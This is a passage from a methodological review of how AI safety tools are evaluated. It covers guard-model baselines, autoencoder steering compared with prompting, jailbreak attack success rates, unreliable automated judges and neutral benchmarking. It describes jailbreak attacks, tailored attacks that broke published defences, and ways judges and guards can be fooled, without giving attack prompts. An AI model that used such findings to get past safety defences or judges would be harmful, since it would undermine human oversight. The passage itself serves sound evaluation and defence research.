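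The study gives good evidence that a high score on public prompts doesn't guarantee a high score on disguised requests, but weak evidence about why. To tell whether memorisation or difficulty explains the gap, researchers would need new prompts in the same style as the public ones, with the same share of harmless items. A guard would do worse on the new prompts if it had memorised the public ones, but not if it merely struggles with disguised requests.

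## Simple baselines that are left out

A comparison can also mislead by leaving out the most informative baseline. Authors usually compare a new tool with other published tools, which differ from it in base model, training data and much else, so a win over them doesn't show which difference mattered. To show that, researchers need a matched control, a baseline that is the same as the new method except for the one ingredient being tested. For a guard model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, the matched control is the same model trained on the same examples without the reasoning.

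Papers can also leave out comparisons with very simple methods, such as a classifier that counts words or a plain instruction to a chatbot. If one of these does as well as the new tool, most users don't need the tool, however much each of its parts contributes to its performance.

### GuardReasoner without the reasoning

Liu and colleagues did train controls for GuardReasoner. They trained the same Llama models to give verdicts without reasoning, once on WildGuard's training data alone (about 87,000 examples) and once on a mixture of four datasets (about 130,000). They trained GuardReasoner on nearly the same mixture, after GPT-4o had added reasoning to each example. The table shows F1 scores for the eight-billion-parameter versions.

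| Training | Prompts | Responses | Refusals | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard data, no reasoning | 74.29 | 74.74 | 87.65 | 78.89 |
| Four datasets, no reasoning | 66.13 | 79.75 | 56.57 | 67.48 |
| Four datasets with reasoning | 80.35 | 80.03 | 89.64 | 83.34 |
| The same, plus extra training on hard examples | 81.09 | 80.97 | 90.06 | 84.04 |

Reasoning beats the matched control, which was trained on four datasets, by 15.9 points, but it beats the control trained on WildGuard data alone by only 4.5 points.

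About 70% of the 15.9 points comes from refusal detection (own calculation), where the matched control did far worse than the one with less data. Missing labels could explain this. WildGuard's data covers refusals, but the other three datasets, which supply a third of the mixture, mainly label harmful content. If their examples had no refusal label, the control may have learned to omit the refusal verdict. Its shorter answers fit this explanation, since the 8B control wrote 17.1 tokens per query and scored 56.57 on refusals, while the 3B control wrote 20.1 and scored 73.38. GuardReasoner could have avoided the problem if GPT-4o filled in the missing verdicts while writing the reasoning. In that case, part of its lead comes from better labels.

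On responses, where the matched control seems to have worked properly, reasoning adds only 0.3 points at this size.

Liu and colleagues give the learning rate, batch size and number of training passes for GuardReasoner, but they describe no separate tuning for the controls. Settings that suit a model writing 260 tokens per answer may not suit one writing 17. Training the matched 8B control took about 21 GPU-hours, compared with 31 for GuardReasoner, so the team could probably have tried several settings.

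WildGuard is a rough check on the other control, because its makers trained it on the same data without reasoning. It averages 81.96 in Liu and colleagues' tables, 3.1 points more than their control, even though it started from an older base model. The control was therefore probably weaker than it needed to be. Before the extra training on hard examples, the model trained with reasoning scores 1.4 points higher than WildGuard, and some of that difference may come from the three additional datasets.

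The paper calls the two controls "comparable" and concludes that mixing the datasets brings no significant improvement. That is fair for the smaller models, but at 8B the mixture lowered the average by 11.4 points. The text gives the gain from reasoning only for the 1B model, as 6.30 points over the matched control. This figure is based on a printed average of 74.71 for that control, but the control's three task scores average 72.28 (own calculation). Either the gain was 8.7 points or one of the task scores is a misprint.

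Reasoning probably helps, since the model trained with it beats the better control's average at all three sizes, by 4 to 8 points. But at 1B and 3B, the control trained on WildGuard data detects refusals better than the reasoning model, by just under 2 points. A cleaner experiment would train a model on the WildGuard data alone, with reasoning added, and compare it with the existing control. The result matters to users because GuardReasoner-8B takes 36 milliseconds per query and the matched control takes 14.

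Switching off the finished guard's reasoning is not a good substitute for this experiment. When Hoover and colleagues did so, the guard's average score on ordinary safety test sets fell. But the drop may overstate what reasoning adds, because a model that has learned to always reason first is at a disadvantage when it has to answer immediately.

### Prompting as the missing competitor

Some safety researchers want to control a model by changing its internal activity, the long lists of numbers it computes while reading and writing. They can use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that splits this activity into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept that people can understand, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers can then use a feature to detect its concept, or strengthen the feature to steer the model towards that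 concept.

The obvious alternative to steering a model is to ask it in words. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering methods, including some based on autoencoders, with prompting and with fine-tuning (further training of the model). It used two of Google's Gemma 2 models and tested 500 concepts at each of two layers per model. The concepts came from existing labels for the autoencoders' features, which should have given the autoencoders an advantage.

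For each concept, the steered model responded to ten ordinary instructions. Another language model gave each response separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a response that scores zero on any of them scores zero overall. The team tried 14 steering strengths, chose the one that scored best on five of the instructions and reported its score on the other five.

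For detection, they measured the AUROC, which is the chance that a method scores a text containing the concept higher than a text without it. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1, the team's own new method | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
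| Autoencoder, feature chosen by its existing label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Autoencoder, feature chosen using labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Word counts | – | 0.914 |

The difference in means is a very simple method. Researchers average the model's activity over texts with a concept, subtract the average over texts without it, and push the model in the resulting direction. This method beat the autoencoders at both tasks, and prompting steered the model far better than either method.

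In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) raise the objection that prompting is an unfair baseline because companies train these models to follow instructions, though they accept that the comparison matters for most practical uses. Whether it is fair depends on what a paper claims. A prompt is the better way to make a chatbot mention baseball, but changing a feature reveals more about what that feature does inside the model. Safety researchers may also want a form of control that a user can't talk the model out of, which AxBench doesn't test.

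On the detection test, a classifier based on word counts did about as well as the better autoencoder set-up, without using the model's internals. Wu and colleagues point out that word counts exploit statistical biases in text written by a language model, which is what the test contained. A strong score from a simple baseline can therefore mean that the test is too easy, that the complicated method adds little, or both.

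### When the critic's baseline is weak

Wu and colleagues were also proposing their own method in AxBench, and they configured the autoencoders they compared it with. Using labelled examples to choose the feature raised the autoencoders' detection AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917. They acknowledge that poor automatic labels explain at least part of the autoencoders' weak results. Better detection didn't lead to better steering, however, so labels that describe when a feature is active may be the wrong basis for choosing features to steer with.

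Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) chose features differently in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*. They strengthened each feature while the model read the neutral words "In my experience," and measured how much more probable the words associated with that feature became. They then discarded features that had little effect. The table compares their results on the larger Gemma model with scores from AxBench.

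| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, as reported in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Autoencoder, rerun without discarding features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Autoencoder, with the strictest filter | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA, as reported in AxBench | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting, as reported in AxBench | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but much of it appeared in their rerun, before they had discarded any features. The rerun accounts for just under a third of the gain over AxBench at layer 20 and three quarters at layer 31 (own calculation). Compared with the rerun, the filter improved the scores by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31.

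They suggest that the supposedly identical baseline scored nearly three times as high in the rerun because they sampled different instructions or because the language model that judges the responses is unstable. Different instructions can't explain much of the gap. With 500 concepts per layer and instructions drawn separately for each, chance should shift the difference between two averages by only about 0.04 (own calculation), but the scores at layer 31 differ by 0.25. The judge or some other part of the set-up is a more likely cause.

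The filtered scores also seem to cover only the concepts whose features passed the filter, while the scores for LoRA and prompting cover all 500. A filter ten times more lenient removed about 60% of a separate sample of features from every layer. If the concepts that remain are easier to steer towards, LoRA might also score higher on them. A matched comparison would score every method on these concepts. It would also report how many concepts were removed, because a user who wants one of those has no feature to strengthen.

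Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the labels instead. They took posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, and looked for features that were active on posts with a particular tag, such as "baseball". They kept the 50 best matches and chose a steering strength for each. On tags from several forums, the autoencoders scored close to AxBench's result for LoRA but still below prompting.

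Jørgensen and Hansen didn't train LoRA on the new labels, so its score comes from AxBench's original concepts. The new labels seem easier, since prompting also did clearly better on them, and LoRA might have improved too. Jørgensen and Hansen also present choosing a strength for each feature as a change from AxBench, although Wu and colleagues describe choosing one for every concept. Jørgensen and Hansen's best evidence is the score for including the concept, where the new labels mostly closed the gap with prompting, while a large gap remained with the original labels.

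How best to choose features is still unsettled. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the common practice of picking the features with the highest statistical scores is suboptimal across several methods and tasks. AxBench's score for autoencoders is therefore a poor estimate of what they can do. But its finding that prompting steers better than autoencoders has held up, even in work by researchers trying to defend autoencoders.

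### Improving both sides of a comparison

Researchers also train probes on a model's internal activity. Probes are small classifiers that detect something about the text the model is reading. A safety team might use one to watch for deception or dangerous requests. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested whether probes work better on autoencoder features than on the raw activity. The researchers collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as judging whether a headline appeared on the front page.

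One test of autoencoder probes imitates a practitioner who already has five ordinary methods, including logistic regression. For each task, the practitioner picks the method that does best on validation data and then measures it on test data. The researchers repeated this with autoencoder probes added to the options. If the probes are useful, the test scores should rise. This is fairer than asking whether the probes ever win, because with 113 tasks and many versions of the probe, some wins will happen by luck.

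With plenty of training data, the practitioner chose an autoencoder probe on 14 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly. The probes also didn't improve average performance when training data was scarce or one class was rare. When some training labels were wrong, or the test texts differed from the training texts, the validation data was no longer a reliable guide, so the team compared single methods directly. Autoencoder probes didn't beat logistic regression in those comparisons either.

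An earlier study by Anthropic researchers had found a small advantage for autoencoder probes on one dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues looked for the reason and found that improving only the autoencoder probes, and not the baseline, can produce such a result. At first, both kinds of probe used the model's activity only at the last token of each text, and autoencoder probes won on 2.2% of tasks. When the team let the autoencoder probes use the whole text but kept the baseline on the last token, the win rate rose to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when they gave the baseline the whole text too, using a probe that learns which tokens to weight most.

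These percentages come from small counts. They fit 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46 tasks (own calculation), although the paper describes using 60 for this experiment. The drop from 9 wins to 4 is only weak evidence by itself, but it agrees with the results on the full collection.

The same thing happened when the researchers used autoencoders to find faults in datasets. In a set of human and AI-written texts, one of the most informative features responded mainly to punctuation. This led them to notice that the AI texts more often ended with a full stop, so a classifier could tell the two apart without learning anything about style. Ordinary logistic regression, run over 2.8 million tokens of other text, also responded most to punctuation.

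Kantamneni and colleagues rightly conclude that the baseline could have given them the same insight, but they already knew what to look for. They had first noticed the problem by using the autoencoder, whose ready-made feature descriptions made it easy to spot. A fair test of the two methods for finding dataset faults would give one team the autoencoder and another the simple probe, then count how many each team finds in datasets new to both.

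The researchers concede that more work on autoencoder probes might make them competitive. They mainly recommend putting equal effort into the proposed method and the baselines, which would have helped both AxBench and its critics.

### Simple baselines written by a language model

Building a good simple baseline takes time that authors would rather spend on their own method, and reviewers rarely have the means to build one. *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* tests whether a language model can build them instead. The researchers took 36 prediction tasks from papers in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals that had introduced deep learning methods. For each task, Claude Opus 5 wrote one program, which could run for half an hour on four processor cores, with no graphics card, internet access or pretrained models. They repeated this five times per task.

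They measured how much of the deep model's advantage over a trivial predictor the new baseline recovered. A trivial predictor might always give the average value or the most common class.

Share recovered = (baseline − trivial predictor) / (deep model − trivial predictor)

If the trivial predictor scores 0.50, the deep model 0.90 and the baseline 0.88, the baseline has achieved 95% of the deep model's gain over the trivial predictor. Across the 36 tasks, the median share was 95.5% and the mean was 85.7%. On 12 tasks, the typical baseline matched or beat the deep model.

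These baselines are simple mainly in that they require few resources. The instructions called for a "reasonable" model, and 47 of the 157 programs that produced a score used PyTorch, a library for building neural networks. Another 23 programs failed, and counting them as zero lowers the mean to 79.6%. In at least 23 tasks, the documentation included the deep model's score, which gave Claude a target but no test answers. The researchers compared the baselines with published scores rather than rerunning the deep models, so differences in data or procedure may explain some of the wins and losses.

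The share of a system's advantage that a baseline recovers also depends heavily on the trivial predictor. On DynaBench, the test of business rules, DynaGuard-8B has an F1 of 73.1 and GPT-4o-mini has 70.1. GPT-4o-mini recovers 96% of DynaGuard's advantage over a program that flags nothing, which scores 0, but only 58% of its advantage over a program that flags everything, which scores 65.9 (own calculation). A guard paper that reported this measure would have to justify its choice of trivial predictor.

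The study makes cost a weaker excuse for leaving out a simple baseline. Many guard papers have the labelled training data, fixed test set and single score that the method needs. In a follow-up on nine tasks, the median share recovered fell only from 0.88 to 0.82 when Claude had the data but no text from the paper. Without training data, it fell to 0.17. Reviewers could therefore build such a baseline more easily for a guard with public training data, such as WildGuard, than for Llama Guard, whose training data is private.

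But none of the 36 tasks involved guard models or steering, so the 95.5% is weak evidence of how much of a guard's lead a simple baseline would recover. The study excluded pretrained models, while guards start from language models that have already learned a lot about text. The six tasks with the lowest shares all used raw inputs, such as sequences or atomic coordinates, instead of ready-made tables, though baselines did well on some other tasks with raw inputs. A small pretrained language model with a good prompt or a little fine-tuning would be a stronger simple baseline for a guard.

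A guard also has to work on messages from people who are trying to get past it. A word-count classifier might match an expensive guard on a fixed test set but fail as soon as users learn which words to avoid. Matching the guard's F1 would show that results on the test set don't justify the guard's extra cost, but not that a company could safely replace it.

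## Attack strength and judges in tests of defences

The guards in the earlier sections were tested on fixed sets of texts. Tests of defences are harder to compare because someone also has to attack the system. A jailbreak is a prompt meant to get a model to do something its safety training was meant to prevent. A defence is anything developers add to stop this, such as a guard model, a safety instruction or further training. Researchers usually report the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack got a harmful answer. A low rate may mean that the defence is good, that the attack was weak, or that the judge (the model that labels answers as harmful or not) missed some harmful answers.

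*Position: LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2026) divides the testing of a defence into three stages and finds problems in each: choosing a set of harmful requests, running the attacks, and generating and judging the model's answers.

### The harmful requests

Most public test sets have 100 to 500 harmful requests, and some papers use as few as 40. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval runs from 42% to 58%. If attacks succeed 10% of the time against one defence and 15% against another, a team would need about 350 requests per defence for the gap to reach two standard errors (own calculation, assuming separate samples).

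Some of the requests used to test defences aren't harmful. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) inspected 160 requests from a large comparison of jailbreaks and found questions such as how to use adult dating apps successfully. Of the ten requests about political activities, only one clearly broke OpenAI's policy. A defence that refuses everything gets a perfect score on such a set, so Beyer and colleagues want every paper to also report how often the defended model refuses harmless requests.

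They also recommend using the full test set for a paper's main claims and a small, fixed subset during development. They concede that this takes a lot of compute, since some attacks need hundreds of thousands of model runs per request, and that larger sets would exclude some academic teams. Fifty requests can be enough to show that a defence fails almost completely, but not that it is slightly better than another.

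### Equal attack effort

An attacker who can try more times will succeed more often. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) gave competing attacks of the same type the same number of queries. They also sent 100 harmful requests without an attack, and counted a request as successful if the judge flagged any of its answers.

| Attempts per request | Vicuna | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3 | GPT-4o |
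|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 58% | 46% | 16% | 7% |
| 15 | 83% | 56% | 22% | 7% |
| 36 | 94% | 63% | 26% | 8% |
| 80 | 98% | 67% | 27% | 11% |

If a team tested its own useless defence on Vicuna with 5 attempts per request and a competitor's equally useless defence with 80, its own would appear 40 points better.

Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison that gave one attack many more tries than the other. The team reported a success rate of 89% for its new attack and 31% for an older one, but it picked the most promising of 392 answers per request for the new attack and generated only one for the older attack. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries.

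Attacks that use the same number of queries can still need very different amounts of computation. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, measured the computation that three attacks needed to succeed on half of the requests. Against one model with eight billion parameters, the highest figure was about 20 times the lowest (own calculation). *AdversariaLLM* (2025) describes software that records queries, time and computation for each attack, and counts the resources used to find a prompt separately from those used to generate answers to it. Beyer and colleagues recommend fixing either the attacker's resources or the success rate, then comparing the other.

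The choice of attack can reverse a ranking. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B and a version with extra safety training, allowing ten queries per request. The columns give the success rates of three attacks, identified only by name.

| Model | GCG | PAIR | JailBroken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 36% | 98% | 86% |
| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 67% | 75% | 83% |

Testing with only GCG would suggest that safety training had made the model much easier to break, while testing with only PAIR would suggest the opposite. A fair comparison therefore needs several attacks as well as equal effort. Some of the attacks should be designed for each defence, because a defence may stop only the attacks its designers had in mind. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which tailored attacks broke 12 recent defences, mostly with success rates above 90%, although the original papers had reported rates near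 zero.

Small differences in code can also change an attack's success rate. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on Llama 3.1 8B using several set-ups that a careful researcher might choose. Success rates ranged from 71% to 85% with a system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives the model) and fell to 47% without one. Each figure comes from 100 requests, so chance may explain part of the 14-point range, but not the drop to 47%. In another test, a formatting error lowered the attack's success rate from 91% to 63%. A team that made the same error would overestimate its defence.

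### Generation settings

A model usually picks each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Many safety tests set it to zero, so the model always picks the most probable word. Beyer and colleagues object that deployed chatbots rarely use this setting, and that a model that looks safe at zero may still give harmful answers fairly often in normal use.

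Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, had four models each answer 876 harmful requests 20 times, using four temperatures and five random seeds. Depending on the model, the judge's verdict changed at least once across the 20 answers for 18% to 28% of requests. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer matched the overall verdict 98.7% of the time at temperature zero and 90.3% at temperature 1. The judge caused some of these changes, since a second judge raised Llama's share of unstable requests from 27% to 32%. Many of the changes would cancel out in an average over hundreds of requests.

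Temperature matters more when the attacker has many attempts. In Chouldechova and colleagues' experiment on Llama 2, the success rate for a single answer stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures. The chance of at least one success in 49 answers rose with temperature, because more of the requests that had almost never succeeded began to succeed occasionally. Two defences tested at different temperatures might therefore look equally good after one attempt and very different after 49.

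Every defence should also be tested with the same maximum answer length, because earlier work found that measured success rates fall as answers get longer. Luo and Han used a temperature of 1 for repeated attempts and the same length limit for all models that don't reason before answering.

### How judge errors change a comparison

Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the success rate a judge will report on average:

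Apparent rate = (true rate × share of successes caught) + ((1 − true rate) × false-positive rate)

Suppose an attack succeeds 10% of the time and the judge catches 90% of the successes. If the judge also wrongly flags 5% of the harmless answers, the reported attack success rate is 9% + 4.5% = 13.5%. If it wrongly flags 20%, the reported rate is 9% + 18% = 27%. The reported rate doubles even though the defence is equally good in both cases.

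Using the same judge for every defence doesn't solve this, because a defence can change how a model writes and therefore how often the judge is wrong. In the invented example below, the same judge scores every system.

| System | True rate | Successes caught | False-positive rate | Apparent rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 20% | 90% | 5% | 22% |
| Defence A, normal writing | 10% | 90% | 5% | 13.5% |
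| Defence B, garbled refusals | 10% | 90% | 20% | 27% |
| Defence C, apologises before complying | 20% | 50% | 5% | 14% |

Defence B halves the true rate but seems to make the model less safe. Defence C looks almost as good as defence A, although it has no effect.

Defence B resembles an existing method called circuit breakers, which trains a model to produce incoherent text when it starts to write something unsafe. Beyer and colleagues cite a study in which judges wrongly flagged such models more often than ordinary ones. Defence C is a plausible risk because *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an audit of judges discussed below, cites a finding that an apology at the start of an answer can strongly sway judges.

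A judge can be equally accurate on two systems and still make one look easier to break when it isn't. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed 50% of the time on both systems and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but the measured success rates are 60% and 46%. This happens if the judge correctly flags 90% of successful attacks and wrongly flags 30% of harmless answers on the first system, but the corresponding rates on the second are 76% and 16% (own calculation).

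A similar effect appears in a real comparison, OpenAI's test of its o1 model and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 313 harmful requests. By Beyer and colleagues' reading of the published chart, an automated judge rated o1 safe on 87.5% of the requests and Claude on 78.9%, a statistically significant gap. With human labels, the figures were 92% and 90%, and the gap was no longer significant. Beyer and colleagues accept OpenAI's broader conclusion that o1 was an improvement, because larger internal tests also supported it.

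False positives also add up over repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, and its errors are independent, a model that refuses every time has a 39% chance of at least one false "success" in 50 attempts. At 5%, the chance is 92% (own calculation). Real errors tend to cluster on particular requests, so the effect would usually be smaller, but it still puts defences that face more attempts at a disadvantage.

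Researchers who know a judge's error rates can correct for them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses a formula that reverses the one above:

Corrected rate = (apparent rate − false-positive rate) / (share of successes caught − false-positive rate)

For defence B, this gives (27% − 20%) / (90% − 20%), or the true 10%. But if the team had measured the judge's errors only on the undefended model, it would subtract 5% instead of 20% and get 26%. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that reusing error rates measured on one model to correct another's scores can even reverse a comparison. In a test on exam questions, the corrected scores ranked the less accurate of two models higher, with high confidence. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's errors separately for each model.

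### An audit of automated judges

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares automated judges with 6,642 human labels. The researchers ran five kinds of test on four open models, from plain requests to optimised attacks. People rated each answer from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 or more counting as harmful. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, four judges did only slightly better than chance on average.

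Accuracy also depended on the combination of attack, model and topic. For plain requests, one judge's accuracy ranged from 45% on answers from a Llama model to 58% on those from a larger Gemma model. Changing the decision threshold didn't help much, because the judges often ranked harmful answers no higher than harmless ones. Combining judges didn't solve the problem either, because sometimes almost all of them reached the same wrong verdict.

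The coin-flip result applies to difficult cases, because the researchers saved labelling time by labelling only answers that another judge had flagged as harmful. This left out most ordinary refusals. Suppose two judges make the same mistakes, and each catches 90 of 100 harmful answers and wrongly flags 45 of 900 harmless ones. Both are right 94.5% of the time. But if researchers test the second judge on a balanced sample of answers flagged by the first, it will call all of them harmful and score 50% (own calculation).

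*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) reports better results on another sample that favoured difficult cases. GPT-4o matched the human label on 103 of 132 answers (78%) and Llama Guard on 102 (77%). This sample left out answers that people had found ambiguous, which probably made it easier.

Flagged answers still matter most for a success rate because they are counted as successes. The audit multiplied each reported rate by the judge's precision on that attack's answers. In one case, the attack with the highest reported rate had the lowest rate after this correction. That attack can make up to 10,000 attempts per request, which creates many chances for a false positive. The correction doesn't add back successes the judge missed, so the new rates may be too low.

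The size of the problem is also uncertain because of an apparent error in the paper. It reports 1,437 labelled answers as harmful (78%) and 5,205 as harmless (22%), but the percentages are the wrong way round for those counts. If the counts are correct, only about a fifth of the flagged answers were harmful.

The audit didn't test defences, though the researchers expect that some, including circuit breakers, could make judges even less reliable. Its results still weaken any claim that a new defence beats an older one by a few points if nobody has checked the judge on both defences. Beyer and colleagues compared two common judges on more than five million answers, and the judges' success rates differed by up to 24 points for some models and 25 for some attacks. The comparison had no human labels, so it can't show which judge was right.

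They recommend reporting results from several judges and checking about 100 answers by hand for each new attack or defence. A sample of 100 harmless answers would easily be enough to distinguish a false-positive rate of 5% from 20%, but not from 8% (own calculation). They also acknowledge the view that language is too ambiguous for a perfect judge, that automated judges are the only practical way to test at scale, and that machine learning has often progressed despite flawed measurements.

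### Tests that need no judge

Another solution is to choose goals that are easier to measure. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, argue that current tests mix the question of what counts as harmful with the question of how hard it is to make a model break its rules. They propose studying the second separately. For example, researchers could train a model to hide a key unless it receives a secret input, then test whether an attacker can get the key. A simple program can check whether the key appears in the answer, and researchers know in advance that a successful input exists. A narrow test set, such as requests to use slurs, would also make success easier to measure, because slurs are easier to detect than harm in general.

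They also want researchers to favour open models and shared leaderboards over the newest commercial systems, whose owners can change them without notice. This would make it easier to repeat a comparison under the same conditions.

Schwinn and colleagues concede that simpler tests could widen the gap between research and real threats. In image recognition, some defences that resisted tiny changes to pixels failed when the colours changed. People have also found that simple rewordings get past most leading language models, a weakness that automated attacks had missed. A defence might protect a hidden key well and still let through dangerous advice. Schwinn and colleagues therefore propose using the simpler tests alongside realistic ones. A paper could report both, with people grading a smaller set of realistic answers.

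## Comparisons run by outsiders

If authors weaken their baselines because they want their own method to win, a tester with no method in the comparison should get better results from those baselines. Researchers call such a test a neutral comparison. Researchers in several fields outside AI safety have measured how much neutral testing changes the results.

### How new methods do after their own papers

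Authors almost never report that their own method lost. *The self‐assessment trap* (Norel, Rice and Stolovitzky, 2011) surveyed 57 computational biology papers whose authors had tested their own methods. None presented a method as good but not the best. Most papers that reported the best performance used only one or two metrics. When authors used more than two, most methods did not come first on all of them.

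*A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences* (Boulesteix, Lauer and Eugster, 2013) examined 55 papers that compared classification methods on real data. Of these, 43 introduced a new method, and none concluded that the new method was worse than existing ones. About a third of the 43 claimed that their method was better in general, while the rest claimed similar accuracy, often with some other advantage such as speed. The other 12 papers only compared existing methods, and five of them named no clear winner.

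These surveys can't show how much of the success is real, since a new method should often be better than an old one. In *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods*, Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2021) addressed this problem by comparing results for the same pairs of methods across papers. The methods clean up data from a chip that measures chemical marks on DNA. For each pair, they checked whether the newer method beat the older one in the paper that introduced it, and again in later papers by people who had developed neither. The table shows how often the newer method won, with ties counting as half.

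| Unit | Paper introducing the newer method | Later papers by others |
|---|---|---|
| Whole papers | 18 of 19 (95%) | 49.5 of 77 (64%) |
| Individual experiments | 136.5 of 164 (83%) | 408.5 of 667 (61%) |

The newer methods still won most of the neutral comparisons, so there was real progress, but the papers that introduced them overstated it. Weak baselines may not explain the whole gap, because selective publication favours methods that won their first comparison by luck and would do worse in any second test. Buchka and colleagues also counted wins without measuring their size, and the person who extracted the results knew which papers were neutral.

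A much larger collection of results suggests that authors' own tests correctly identify the best and worst methods but don't correctly order those in between. *A literature-derived benchmarking database for single-ancestry polygenic risk score construction methods* (Sebastian, Yu and Jin, 2026) ranked 14 methods that predict traits and disease risk from a person's genes. The first ranking used 929 pairwise comparisons from papers introducing the methods, and the second used 6,431 from later applications and benchmarks. Both had the same methods in the top two and bottom two places, but one method rose from 10th in the first ranking to 3rd in the second, and another fell from 5th to 11th. The rank correlation between the rankings is about 0.7 (own calculation). The later papers covered more traits, which probably explains some of the differences.

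Readers can also get a partly neutral comparison from a biased paper by ignoring the authors' own method. The Simply Statistics blog post *The self-assessment trap* (2011) describes a series of talks about software that matches short pieces of DNA to a genome. Every speaker's own program came first and another program, Bowtie, came second, so the blogger concluded that Bowtie was the best. WildGuard has a similar record among guard models. It was the closest rival to GuardReasoner in the GuardReasoner paper and the best competitor on English responses in the Qwen3Guard report.

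Boulesteix and colleagues considered this way of reading papers and warned that authors may give all the competitors too little attention. Their ranking could then depend on which competitor works best without careful set-up.

### Why results change with the tester

Two teams can get different results without either one favouring its own method. In *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods*, Nießl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) tested two pairs of methods, using the datasets, competitors and metrics from each method's paper to test the other method in its pair. Three of the four methods did worse, mainly because of the different datasets.

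PINSPlus sorts cancer patients into groups that should differ in survival. In its own paper's tests, it found significant differences for 25 of 34 cancer datasets and clearly beat three competitors. It came sixth of eight methods on the average strength of these differences when tested under the design from the paper on its rival, NEMO. The NEMO design used only ten types of cancer, all among the original 34, and PINSPlus had succeeded on nine of those ten in its own paper. The researchers therefore attribute most of the drop to how each team had prepared the data before running any method.

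NEMO still came first when it was tested under PINSPlus's design. NEMO's inventors had published a benchmark of existing methods a year earlier, and for the new paper they added NEMO's results to it. They had designed most of the test before they had a method to promote. This is only one case, but it suggests that a design made for a neutral purpose can produce results that hold up better.

Even a neutral tester has to choose a design, and the choice can decide the ranking. *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options* (Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues, 2021) reanalysed a neutral comparison of 13 methods for predicting patients' survival. It combined nine selections of datasets, two metrics, four ways of filling in missing results and four ways of averaging, which gave 288 versions of the study. Eight of the methods came first in at least one version.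 Four others ranked as high as second, and the remaining method, which uses no information about the individual patient, ranked as high as third. Ten methods came last or tied for last in at least one version.

The choice of metric and datasets changed the rankings most. Some results were more robust than the full range suggests, since a model using only ordinary clinical information came first or second in about half the versions. A neutral tester has less reason than a method's inventor to look for a version that makes the method look good, but a reader of the published study still sees only one of the 288 versions.

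Neutral testers may also know each method less well than its inventor does. *Towards evidence-based computational statistics* (2017) defines a neutral team as one that has no favourite and about equal experience with every method, and concedes that few teams manage this. Nießl and colleagues suggest that differences in expertise, as well as bias, could explain why methods do worse in later papers.

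Outsiders do not necessarily run larger tests either. *The current landscape and emerging challenges of benchmarking single-cell methods* (2025) surveyed 130 papers that only compared methods for analysing individual cells and 152 that introduced new ones. The two groups had broadly similar designs, with a median of six experimental datasets in the comparison-only papers and five in the papers that introduced methods.

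### Who tests guard models

At least four evaluations of guard models come from people who didn't enter a guard of their own. Elias Bassani and Ignacio Sanchez introduced GuardBench, a collection of 40 datasets, in 2024 and later added a public leaderboard. The others are *Poly-Guard* and the benchmarks by Harsh and colleagues and by Artificial Analysis.

| Evaluation | Who ran it | Guards tested | What the testers disclosed about set-up |
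|---|---|---|---|
| GuardBench leaderboard | Two researchers; no funder listed | 15 | Nothing on the leaderboard, where the section on reproducibility reads "Coming soon" |
| *Poly-Guard* | Nine researchers, mostly from universities, two with ties to the company Virtue AI | 19 | Details in an appendix |
| Harsh and colleagues | Three employees of the company Domyn; no funding statement | 14 | A line or two per guard, without the full prompts |
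| Artificial Analysis | A testing firm, in partnership with NVIDIA | 15 (own count) | The prompts and policies it used, with the sampling settings |

GuardBench is now mainly of historical interest. Its leaderboard lacks WildGuard, Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 4, and six of its 15 entries are versions of IBM's Granite Guardian.

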